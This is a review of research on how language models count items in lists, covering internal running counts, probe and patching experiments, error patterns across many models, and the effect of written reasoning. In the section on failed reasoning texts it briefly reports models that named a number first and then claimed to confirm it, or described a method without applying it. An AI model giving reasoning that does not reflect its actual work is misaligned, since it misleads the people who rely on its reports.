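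*RepProbe* (2026), a study of models that count repeated actions in videos, gives the best argument for probes. Its probe reads the final vector at the position where the model begins its answer. The model's output step reads the same vector and is also linear, so any count the probe finds there was available to the model in a usable form. This rules out the objection that the probe does extra computation. The argument does not apply to probes in early layers or at other positions, such as the end of the word in Datta's study.

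Garcia retrained nine digit rows on counting examples, which in effect replaced the model's own readout with a new linear probe. The new rows' success shows that the final vector holds enough information for a better answer. It is not independent evidence that the original model had counted the objects, because the new rows could use length or any other cue available to a probe. Garcia writes that a successful probe is not enough to show that a model can use the information.

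A stronger test would change the count inside the model and leave the output step alone. Gurnee and colleagues did this for characters in a line, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaks changed accordingly. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar test on models that count objects in images, where strengthening the count direction improved accuracy and strengthening random directions reduced it. For word lists, researchers could take a mixed list with seven apples, replace the part of the vector that represents seven with the part for nine, and keep the length the same. If the answer rose by about two, the model would be using the count. If the answer didn't change, the probe would have found a number that the model doesn't use to answer.

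## How models count the items of a list, and how their errors differ

For short lists, there is direct evidence that models use an internal count to answer. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) changed this count inside Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the models' answers changed with it. The lists contained one to nine fruits separated by commas, such as "apple, apple, apple".

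### A running count

The researchers used a method called CountScope to find the count encoded in an item's internal vectors. They copied the vectors into a very short prompt, which contained a placeholder item and a question asking how many items there were, and took the model's answer as the encoded count. Unlike a linear probe, CountScope relies on the model's own output step, so it can detect only information that the model can turn into an answer.

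In lists of one repeated fruit, Qwen's vector for each item encoded that item's number. The third apple's vector gave "3" with an average probability of 1.00, and the ninth gave "9" with 0.84. In lists of different fruits, the count became unreliable after about five items. The fifth fruit's vector gave "5" with a probability of 0.57, and the seventh gave "7" with only 0.07.

The commas carried a clearer count. In lists of different fruits, the third comma gave "4" with a probability of 1.00 and the eighth gave "9" with 0.90. A comma shows that another item is coming, which may be why its count is one ahead. (In models that count objects in images, the researchers found a similar but less reliable count, often in the background, although Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, consider such readings unreliable because the test images are so simple.)

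### Changing the count

In the most convincing experiment, the researchers copied the vectors of the last two items in one list over those of the first two items in another, to make the second list continue the first one's count. Suppose the first list has five apples and the second has six. A model that adds up the items should still answer "6". If each item instead adds one to the count before it, the third apple in the second list should carry "6" and the last one "9". When the question came before the list, Qwen assigned the total predicted by this rule an average probability of 0.82, and Llama assigned it 0.70.

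List length is a less likely explanation here than in the probe studies, because the count changed while the length stayed the same. The researchers also shifted the count by adding the average difference between, say, third items and sixth items. Differences calculated from lists of fruit produced the intended answer on lists of animals in 68% of cases.

The running count cannot be the only method these models use. When the question came after the list, the predicted total had a probability of at most 0.10 with two copied items, yet both models answered lists of identical items just as accurately in that order (92% for Qwen and 94% for Llama).

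The model's answer seems to be the largest count anywhere in the list, which is not always the count at the last item. When the researchers copied the last item of a long list into a shorter one, the answer tended to follow the long list. If the answer always came from the last item, copying the last item of a list of five into a list of eight would give "5", but the model tended to answer "7", the count at the second-to-last item.

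A follow-up study, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026), found errors that fit this rule. When vertical bars split a longer list into parts, the models' count starts again after each bar. For a list with parts of 5, 3 and 6 apples, the largest count is therefore 6 rather than the total of 14. When the models had to give the total straight away, 43.6% of Llama's errors and 13% of Qwen's matched the size of the largest part.

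The count can also start again when the kind of item changes. After two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last peach carries a count of 4, not 9. If apples return after several oranges, their count restarts from one, but a single orange does not reset it. With mixed lists, Llama gave the right count for one kind of fruit 94% of the time, but the right total for all the fruit only 6% of the time. When every fruit in the list was different, it gave the right total 99% of the time. Llama may have interpreted the total as the number of kinds of fruit.

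### How much models rely on commas

When the researchers replaced the model's internal vector for every comma with the one for the first comma, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.75 for lists of identical items and by 0.97 for lists of different ones.

They also changed the commas in the text itself. The table shows the percentage of lists of identical items that each model counted correctly when the question came after the list.

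| Separators | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Commas | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Other marks in place of some commas | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Some commas deleted | 55.6 | 8.3 |
| Some commas repeated | 8.3 | 55.6 |
| None | 97.2 | 19.4 |

Qwen could count repeated words without commas, but irregular commas made it miscount. Llama largely depended on commas. The copying experiment shows the same difference. When the researchers copied two items without the comma between them, the predicted total had a probability of 0.58 in Qwen and 0.17 in Llama. When they copied only the comma, the probability was 0.23 in Qwen and 0.41 in Llama.

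Using a separator regularly matters much more than which one the list uses. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) found little difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars.

### Seven models, several kinds of error

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists to compare their errors. Each list contained one kind of item: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings. There were 20 lists of each kind at every length from 3 to 15 items. The lists had spaces instead of commas between items, and the models had to reply with a single number.

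The table shows the percentage of correct answers for lists of common words. Each percentage is based on 20 lists, so one list changes it by five percentage points.

| Model | 8 items | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95 | 85 | 80 | 95 | 60 | 85 | 60 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 85 | 65 | 100 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 85 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
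| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen 32B was right on every list of 10 items, one of the 20 lists of 11, and 75% of the lists of 12. It nearly always answered "12" for lists of 11 and tended to answer "14" for lists of 15. Over all five kinds of item, it was 40 percentage points more accurate on lists of 10, 12 and 14 than on lists of 11, 13 and 15. Gemma 27B had a gap of 24 points. Attention tracking items less reliably as lists grow would not by itself explain this pattern, because accuracy should then fall steadily with length.

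OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tends to answer with a few mid-range numbers. The answers "11" and "14" made up 42% of its errors across all kinds of item. It counted none of the 100 lists of 13 items correctly, but 47% of the lists of 14, presumably because it often answers "14" whatever the list's length.

On common words, 99% of Llama's wrong answers were too low, as were 95% of OLMo's, and "11" was the most common wrong answer for both models. Llama was right on 69% of all lists of 11 items, compared with 31% of lists of 10 and 18% of lists of 12. A model that often answers "11" will do well on lists of 11 whether or not it has counted the items, so a high score at one length is weak evidence of how far a model can count.

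The models' errors differ consistently enough to show which model made them. Given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models, a classifier identified the model 93% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. But models from the same family can differ. Gemma 2 9B tends to give the same number for longer lists. On lists of common words, it did 30 points worse at even lengths than at odd ones, while Gemma 27B did 25 points better at even lengths.

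The results also make it unlikely that the number of layers is the main limit on counting. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Hasani and colleagues found that the counts from 1 to 9 appeared one after another between about layer 5 and layer 16, and they concluded that higher counts need more layers. That would make sense if each item had to wait for the count of the one before. But Qwen 2.5 14B, with 48 layers, was right on 95% of the lists of 12 common words, while Llama 70B, with 80 layers, got none of them right. (Ait Hou and colleagues ran Llama 70B with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which may have hurt its accuracy.)

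### More tokens, fewer errors

All seven models counted random strings such as "7nyh5" more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though random strings split into the most tokens. This suggests that splitting items into more tokens does not make lists harder to count. The table gives the number of tokens in an example list of 11 items and Qwen 32B's average accuracy over all lengths.

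| Kind of item | Tokens in a list of 11 | Accuracy, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| Common English words | 11 | 70 |
| Words from several languages | 21 | 45 |
| Words from one other language | 23 | 70 |
| Rare English words | 31 | 75 |
| Random strings | 49 | 92 |

This shows that more tokens per item do not always make a list harder to count. The common words alone are strong evidence against tokenization as the cause of the errors, because each is a single token and the models still miscount lists of them.

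However, the comparison doesn't show that splitting an item is harmless. Random strings are also more distinctive than common words, which may make it easier for a model to keep the items apart. If this helps more than the extra tokens hurt, accuracy will rise even though splitting does harm. A cleaner test would use the same words in both conditions but split them into more tokens in one.

Ríos-García and colleagues provide independent evidence that the kind of item matters. They asked four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, to count cities, chemicals, phone numbers and other items in lists without repeats. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for o3 but only 6 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. The models counted phone numbers well, although these averaged more than 7 tokens each, but often had difficulty with symbols, which averaged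 fewer than 3.

In another test, each list had about the same total number of tokens, and large differences remained. But 1,000 tokens hold about 300 cities and only 24 chemicals, so the lists differed greatly in length, which makes this evidence weaker than it seems. A more useful result is that most of the models could copy out a list with tags around each item more reliably than they could count it. They could therefore usually tell where each item began and ended, so the errors must have arisen later.

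### What the probes found on wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's final-layer vector at the point where it answers, using 520 lists of common words. For OLMo, the probe was right and the model wrong on 346 lists, or 66.5%. This overlap follows almost entirely from two separate facts, that the probe was right on 96.2% of all lists and the model was wrong on 69.8%. If these were independent, we would expect both on 0.962 × 0.698 = 67.1% of lists, so the overlap is not by itself strong evidence that the model knew the count.

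The probe's accuracy on lists that the model got wrong is more informative, and it was between 85% and 96% for the seven models. On the same lists, probes trained on shuffled counts scored about 7%, and always guessing the most common length among the errors would have scored 11% to 26%. A probe trained to predict the model's own answer was right on 40% to 76% of the errors, so the true count was easier to read than the number the model was about to give. The difference in accuracy between these two probes was smallest for OLMo and Llama.

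Text length is still a possible cue despite these controls. Qwen 32B's probe, trained on lists of 3 to 10 items, also failed on longer lists, giving about 10 for every one.

The logit lens provides better evidence of readout failure. In a sample of errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15, the middle layers of Qwen 14B, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B favoured the right second digit, and the late layers switched to the wrong one. For lists of 11, Qwen 32B's final probabilities after the initial "1" were 0.885 for "2" and 0.111 for the correct "1". The output vectors for these two digits are very similar, so a small change in a late layer could turn 11 into 12.

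### A repair that works in one model

Because the switch happens late, Ait Hou and colleagues tried to repair it at a late MLP block, the same kind of component that Venkatesh says overwrites the count of repeated words. They multiplied the block's output by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its strength. To avoid picking a layer that worked by luck, they chose the best layer using half of the errors, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits.

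The change repaired 20% of Qwen 32B's errors on lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words, and 25% of Qwen 14B's. In Gemma 27B, which makes the same kind of error, it repaired 5.5%. An earlier test had suggested a success rate of about 69% for Gemma, but that estimate was unreliable because it came from only eight errors, which the researchers had also used to choose the layer.

Even in Qwen 32B, the repair corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Changing the strength of the block mostly traded errors on even lengths for errors on odd ones. Over the range tested, accuracy on even lengths rose from 75.5% to 86.5% as accuracy on odd lengths fell from 65.3% to 58.1%. The unmodified model scores about 84% on even lengths and 59% on odd ones, near the end of the range that favours even lengths, so weakening the block seems to help with odd lengths at the expense of even ones.

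Another method was to add the average difference between the vectors for the right count and the wrong one. At best, this repaired 33% of the errors in Qwen 32B, 43% in Qwen 14B and 28% in Gemma 27B. But on a sample of lists that Gemma had counted correctly, it reduced accuracy from 100% to 35%.

The researchers could not predict where the first repair would work, either. In the original models, it had seemed to work best where the wrong answers were concentrated on a few numbers. Mistral Small 24B's wrong answers were spread out, so the researchers expected almost no effect, but the repair fixed 28% of its errors.

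### Is counting one mechanism?

The running count is the best candidate for a shared mechanism, since it appears in both Qwen and Llama. Models differ much more in how they arrive at an answer, and training seems to be part of the reason. Before instruction tuning, Qwen 32B was already 47 points better on lists of common words with an even number of items than on those with an odd number, and instruction tuning widened the gap to 77 points. OLMo's tendency to answer with middling numbers became clear only late in training. Before that, its wrong answers were mostly small numbers such as 5 and 6.

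These habits affect some ways of answering more than others. When Qwen 32B, Gemma 27B and OLMo had to list the items one by one before giving the total, they were right at least 97% of the time on both odd and even lengths. So these models can count the lists by a different method, much as Qwen 7B and Llama 8B can when the question comes after the list.

It is unclear whether Qwen 32B's running count is correct when its answer is wrong. CountScope could help settle this on a list of 11 items. If the last item encoded "11", the error would be in the readout, and if it encoded "12", the error would be in the running count. The cause could differ for Gemma 27B, even though it makes the same mistake.

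## How far deployed models count, with and without written reasoning

Most of the experiments on lists so far used open models and fewer than 20 items. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, by Tianxiang Dai and Jonathan Fan of Stanford University, tests 205 models, including many that run only on their developers' servers. It measures each model's counting capacity, the length up to which the model returns the exact count more than half the time.

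### Measuring counting capacity

Dai and Fan gave each model lists of one repeated item, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many times "a" occurs. They told the model to return a single integer. The lists started with one item and grew by one at a time until the model's limit was clear. The models could not run code or use other tools.

The first wrong answer would be a poor measure of the limit, because it is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of 296 measurements, the model went on to count at least one longer list correctly. The study therefore looks for the cut that best divides the answers into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. If c₁ of the k answers up to the cut are right, and c₂ of the m answers after it, the fit is

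c₁ ln(c₁/k) + (k − c₁) ln(1 − c₁/k) + c₂ ln(c₂/m) + (m − c₂) ln(1 − c₂/m)

Suppose a model is right on lists of 1 to 5 items, wrong at 6, right at 7 and 8, and wrong from 9 to 12. Splitting the results after 8 items, with a separate accuracy for each side, gives a log-likelihood of −3.0, while splitting after 5 gives −4.2. The split after 8 fits better, so the capacity is 8, even though the first error came at 6. The split counts as a limit only if it fits clearly better than a single accuracy for all the answers, which here gives −8.2.

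Small differences between models mean little because the measured capacities vary between runs. Five repeats of the test near the limits of ten models gave a standard deviation of at most about 7% of capacity. Scans that start from short lists vary more, and a single scan can differ from the others by 20% to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied even more, scoring 102 in the main survey but 60 in two other tests.

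The lengths at which a model fails and the wrong numbers it gives are distinctive enough to identify it. Dai and Fan used this to check a reseller that offered access to several Claude models. The eight Claude names they tested all had capacities of 460 to 480 and nearly identical errors, while the real models' capacities range from 92 to 622. The operator later confirmed that all eight names led to the same model.

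### A median of 50 items

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and Dai and Fan tested such models with this feature on and off. Among the measurements that ended in wrong answers, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, although the test allowed lists of up to 3,000. In the other measurements, the model reached its limit of 8,192 output tokens, so the result is only a lower bound.

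| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 25 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | At least 70 |

Median capacity grew slowly, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text that models accept grew about eightyfold. Some newer models have lower capacities than older ones. Claude Opus stayed near 600 up to version 4.6, then fell to 158 in version 4.7 and 133 in 4.8. The survey includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 (which had a capacity of 317) but not the models released since.

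Accuracy falls abruptly at the limit, typically from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time on lists of 313 items, but at most 20% of the time on lists of 345.

### Errors at round numbers

Past the limit, some wrong answers are off by a fixed amount, often 1 to 5 items but sometimes 50 or 100. Others are the same round numbers whatever the length of the list.

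Gemini 3.7 Flash shows the first pattern clearly. Of its 56 answers past the limit, 47 were wrong, and 32 of those were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of the 56. If the model were making rough estimates, the first digit would usually be right and the last digit would be close to random.

The researchers asked for the answer in words or as separate digits to check whether Gemini 3.7 Flash loses the hundred when it writes out a long number. The same error appeared in about half of the wrong answers in words and almost three quarters of those in separate digits, so the way the model writes the number is not the cause. The model writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and it may lose a block of 100 during that reasoning. Models that answer directly can make similar but smaller errors. For example, the most common wrong answer from Gemma 4 26B was 10 too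 low.

### Changing the symbol or the separator

A model that counted abstract items would do equally well with any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven combinations of item and separator. The table shows the counting capacities of six models with five of these combinations.

| Model | "a", commas | "α", commas | "a", spaces | "a", vertical bars | "a", section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
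| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 177 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 137 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 32 | 17 |

Replacing commas with spaces lowered capacity in 15 of the 16 models. That fits the evidence that models store a clearer running count at commas than at items. Section signs cut the capacity of five models to a third or less but hardly affected three others. The number of tokens per item explained only 1% of the variation within models, so the effect must come mostly from the particular symbols.

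The models still ranked in much the same order whichever symbols the list used. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the symbols for 6%. The rest was random variation and effects specific to one model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6's trouble with section signs. These shares depend on which models are compared. Among six open models with similar capacities, differences between models accounted for 39% and the symbols for 30%.

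### Inside six open models

Dai and Fan also used a probe to read the count from the internal vectors of those six models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. In five of the models, when lists were just past the limit, the count read from the earliest layer tested still rose with each added item, but by 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 1. At the last layer, the count fell as the list grew in all six.

When the researchers moved the vector at the prompt's final token along the probe's direction to change the probe's count, the model nearly always gave the same answer. When they replaced the whole final-layer vector with one from a list of another length, the first token of the answer changed to match that list. The vector therefore determines the answer, but through directions other than the probe's.

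The count at the items' positions matters more, at least in some models. The researchers shifted this count by up to 8 at every item from a chosen point in the list onwards. In the middle layers of Gemma 4 26B, each unit of shift moved the answer by about 0.5. The effect was 0.4 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 0.2 in the larger gpt-oss-120b, and close to zero in the other three models. Beyond the counting limit, the effect was at most 0.1 in any model.

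A third experiment tested whether a model continues from the count stored at recent items. The researchers copied the internal vectors of the last few items of a shorter list (say, 20 items) over those of a longer one (say, 30 items), then added 5 new items to the longer list. The model would answer 25 if it continued from the copied count, or 35 if it reread the text. The answer exactly matched the one expected from the copied count in 10 of 13 cases in gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 in Gemma and 7 of 18 in gpt-oss-120b.

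In gpt-oss-20b this worked only when they copied eight items. Copying one, two or four had no effect, so the count does not pass from item to item through a single vector. In the much shorter lists that Hasani and colleagues had studied earlier, copying two items was often enough.

Dai and Fan also tested mixed lists, in which the number of target items and the total length varied separately. Probes could decode both quantities, and the cosine similarity between their directions ranged from 0.01 to 0.42, so most of the six models represent the two fairly separately. But probes trained on homogeneous lists did not work on mixed ones, which adds to the suspicion that those probes partly decode length. The models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, even though the counts were far below their limits for homogeneous lists. Counting capacity therefore overstates how well these models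 count one kind of item among others.

### Why reasoning often adds little

Dai and Fan compared capacity with and without written reasoning in the 77 models where they could confirm that reasoning was switched off. The median change was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Half of the changes lay between a loss of 3 items and a gain of 7.

A shortage of tokens explains little of this. Sixteen models ran out of tokens before reaching a clear limit. When the researchers gave those models four times as many tokens, the median change across all 77 models rose only from 0 to 1 item, though ten of the sixteen still did not reach a clear limit.

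The median hides some large effects. Several DeepSeek models could count only 10 to 15 items directly but reached 70 to 85 with reasoning and the larger token allowance. Gemma 4 26B fell from 83 items to about 40 because it kept recounting the list until it ran out of tokens.

Dai and Fan attribute this to the lack of landmarks in a list of identical items. A model counting different words can write "40: river" and continue from the word after "river", but in a list of a's, writing "40: a" doesn't help it find the fortieth item again.

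Other tasks support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count 89 items, followed a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word" and kept a running total through at least 320 written additions and subtractions. Each line was different, so the model could tell which one came next. In another test, models had to track four objects as they swapped places. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow more swaps, by a median factor of 4.6, but raised their counting capacity by a factor of only 1.07.

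However, missing landmarks cannot be the whole explanation. When asked only to copy a list of identical items, Claude Sonnet 5 copied up to 448 items exactly. If it numbered each item as it copied, it could in principle count five times further than it does. It may not try this, or adding the numbers may make it lose its place.

The copying limit also matters for models that can run code. A program can count the items in a list exactly, but the model may add or drop items if it has to copy a very long list into the program.

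### What the failed reasoning texts contain

Dai and Fan used a language model to help sort 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong answer. In 35% of them, the model being tested counted text it had generated itself. It copied out the list or wrote a numbered sequence, then reported where that sequence stopped. Many of these sequences ended at a round number, and one ran to 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual list.

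In another 28%, the model kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens, or reached a number that never appeared in its answer. In 22%, it made a real attempt but got something wrong, such as the size of the last group. In the remaining 15%, the reasoning had little to do with the answer. The model either described a method without applying it or named a number at the start and then claimed to confirm it.

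Some correct answers had just as little support in the written reasoning. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct. This suggests that it had estimated the total internally and did not need the written count. But some developers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the missing steps may have been in the full text.

### Splitting a list and adding the parts

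If identical items lack landmarks, putting marks between them should make written steps more useful. Hasani and colleagues tested this by dividing lists of one repeated word with vertical bars. The model had to write the count for each part and add the counts. Each part had 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The table compares this split-and-add method with its two components used separately. It shows the percentage of lists that each model counted correctly.

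| Model and number of items | Plain list, direct answer | Plain list, written steps | Marked parts, direct answer | Marked parts, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B, 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o, 51–60 | 70 | 58 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
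| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51–60 | 52 | 95 | 82 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |

Asking for written steps without marking the parts did little for Qwen and GPT-4o and made Llama worse on the shorter lists. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. Marking the parts without asking for written steps made Qwen, GPT-4o and Llama worse in most cases, since their internal count restarts at each bar that separates the parts. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, which has extra training in mathematics, could often add up the parts without writing them down. On lists of 41 to 50 items, it scored 75% when answering directly and 52% with written steps.

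Attention patterns in Qwen 2.5 7B show how the method works. When the model writes the count for part 2, it attends mainly to the last item and last comma of that part, where the internal count is complete. When it writes the total, it attends to the counts it has just written and hardly at all to the list.

Hasani and colleagues confirmed the second step by swapping internal vectors between two answers. In one example, the first answer has parts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and the second has parts of 5, 6 and 3 (total 14). Swapping the vectors for the middle parts changes the totals to 21 and 12, although the written numbers stay the same. The model therefore adds the numbers represented in its internal vectors at those positions.

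Most of the remaining errors came from counting the parts. GPT-4o added its part counts correctly every time. Qwen 2.5 7B's errors increased faster than the number of parts alone would explain. If it were right 95% of the time with two parts, its accuracy per part would be about 97.5%, and it would get all six parts of a longer list right about 86% of the time. But it scored 24% on lists of 41 to 50 items, so longer lists must also have made individual parts harder to count or the total harder to add.

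Labels helped more than bars: Qwen 2.5 7B was right on 64% of lists with 31 to 40 items when each part began with "part1:", "part2:" and so on, compared with 38% when bars divided the parts. A label shows which part a written count belongs to, whereas with bars the model has to keep track of which part it is in. In both cases the researchers had already divided the list into parts of a manageable size. A model that had to divide a long list itself could lose its place.

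### Following a count through a written list

When the items differ, a model can use their content to keep its place. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid up to 20 short records about cities in long passages and asked models how many there were. In 12 comparisons between a reasoning mode and a direct mode, written reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. In passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers was 100% for 3 records, 30% for 10 and 0% for 20.

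Suppose a passage has records for Lima, Oslo and Cairo. A model that answers directly has to collect information about all three at the end of the prompt. Some of its attention heads spread their attention over most of the records, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. But the vectors they collect from are hard to tell apart. In Qwen3 8B, with ten records in the passage, a simple classifier could identify a record's place in the order from its vector only 46% of the time.

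A model that reasons first writes the cities down one at a time. Just before it writes "Lima", some attention heads attend mainly to the Lima record. After "Lima", they attend mainly to the Oslo record, and then to the Cairo record. In one example with ten records, a single head gave the next record about 90% of the attention it gave to all ten. Switching off the heads with the strongest pattern raised the rate at which the model failed to list the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen3 8B and 80 points in Gemma 4 E4B. Switching off random heads in the same layers raised it by 10 points or less.

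Each written item also carries information about progress. The same kind of classifier identified an item's place in the written list 98% of the time. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced one item's vectors with those of a later item. If the vectors for "Cairo" replace those for "Oslo", the model should behave as if it had already listed Cairo and go on to a fourth record, if there is one. Qwen skipped ahead this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. The written lists had no numbers, so the models were not simply continuing from a printed "3".

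This experiment doesn't prove that the model uses an internal number to find its place. The copied vectors also contain the name of the city, so the model could be using Cairo as a landmark and looking for whatever comes after it, which would not require a count. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors carry both kinds of information.

Once the list is complete, the model gets the total from its own text. Erasing the internal vectors for the original records at that point left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the vectors for the written list reduced accuracy to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma.

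Errors can still build up over a long list. If the model misses each record with probability γ, independently of the others, it gets all N of them right with probability

(1 − γ)^N

With γ = 0.02, this is 90% for 5 records and 67% for 20. If a longer passage raises γ to 0.05, the figures fall to 77% and 36%. This matches the results, in which reasoning was least reliable on long passages with many records.

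Training on written lists may be enough to produce this method. Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers to count characters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one that learned to write out each matching character before answering reached 95% accuracy, and the one that learned to answer directly reached 21%.

### Giving every letter the same weight

A correct count gives every item the same weight, wherever it occurs. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested whether models do this. They showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per message, and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. A typical sequence had 22 of one letter and 18 of the other. From the models' answers, they estimated how much a letter at each position affected the choice:

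y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here y is the model's preference for the first letter over the second, x is +1 where the first letter appears and −1 where the second does, and the w's are the weights. For a correct count, all the weights are equal.

When the models answered directly, they gave the last few letters far more weight than the rest and, in most conditions, did no better than guessing. If the 22 A's came mostly early and the 18 B's mostly late, a model would tend to choose B. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they weighted the letters nearly equally and their answers improved. The C-RASP results show that a transformer can in principle compare two counts without written steps, so this failure seems to come from what the models have learned.

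With and without written reasoning, the final step attended mostly to the beginning and end of the sequence, so the improvement did not come from attending more evenly to the letters. In the reasoning texts that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the model went back through the letters, wrote down counts and sometimes rechecked them. The final step attended partly to those written counts.

Xue and colleagues conclude that reasoning builds a new count rather than helping the model report one it already had. They did not use probes to look for an existing count, so their evidence does not settle the matter. The uneven weights do suggest that any count behind the direct answers was poor.

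When the models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each whether they had been right, their direct answers became worse and more confident.

### When written steps help

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the tasks differ in how easily a model can keep its place.

| Task | Items | Landmarks in the text | Number of items | Effect of written reasoning |
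|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous list (Dai and Fan) | Identical | None | 1 to over 600 | No change in median capacity |
| Plain list (Hasani and colleagues) | Identical | None | 11–100 | Little gain or a loss, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| List in marked parts (Hasani and colleagues) | Identical | Bars or labels | 11–100 | Large gain |
| Records in a passage (Shan and colleagues) | Different | The records' own content | 1–20 | Large gain |
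| Comparing two letters (Xue and colleagues) | Two kinds, repeated | A separate message for each letter | 20–60 | Large gain |

The strongest evidence for landmarks comes from the two tests by Hasani and colleagues, which kept the items and lengths the same and changed only the marks and the instructions about them. The other studies differ in several ways at once. Shan and colleagues, for example, used different items but never more than 20, so their results do not show whether a model could list several hundred records reliably.

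Written reasoning can help most where direct answers fail early, as they did for DeepSeek's models and in the tasks with hidden records and alternating letters. A model that can already count 500 identical items directly would need to write a very long and accurate list to do better. In Dai and Fan's tests, models used 9 to 230 reasoning tokens per item, so counting 500 items this way could take up to 115,000 tokens.

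### Counting capacity and long tasks

Dai and Fan are interested in counting because they see it as the simplest case of keeping track of something that changes at every step and isn't written down in any one place in the text. An AI agent working on a long project may need the same ability. If so, models that can count further should also complete longer tasks.

The researchers compared counting capacity with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length, in minutes, of the tasks a model can complete. Across 24 models, the rank correlation was 0.83. Better models tend to do well on everything, so they also controlled for a general index of ability, which lowered the correlation to 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.87.

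This relationship came from a screen of 66 benchmarks, which makes a chance result more likely, but the relationship remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. It is less certain that counting capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon. Adding counting capacity to the general index improved predictions for developers left out of the fit, but the interval for the improvement included zero.

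The relationship between counting capacity and time horizon can be loose. Claude Opus 4 had a capacity of 627 and a time horizon of 100 minutes, while GPT-5.2 had a capacity of 152 and a time horizon of 352 minutes. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes with almost no change in capacity. Capacity fell sharply in the later Opus models, but they had no published time horizons, so it is unclear whether their time horizons fell too.

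A more direct test is whether other tasks use up the same capacity. Dai and Fan asked two models to count while doing a second task. Following a chain of words reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, but most of the other tasks had little more effect than extra text of the same length. That reduction could also come from general interference between two tasks. Dai and Fan do not claim that an agent needs to be able to count, and a correlation across 24 models cannot show that it does.

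## Which benchmarks test counting and which test access to letters

Tests that use lists of identical items measure counting capacity, but most published counting scores come from other kinds of test. A test has construct validity if its score measures the skill it is named for, and many counting tests don't meet this standard. A model can give a wrong number for reasons other than bad counting, and some tests with "counting" in their name never require a count.

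### Tests of letters

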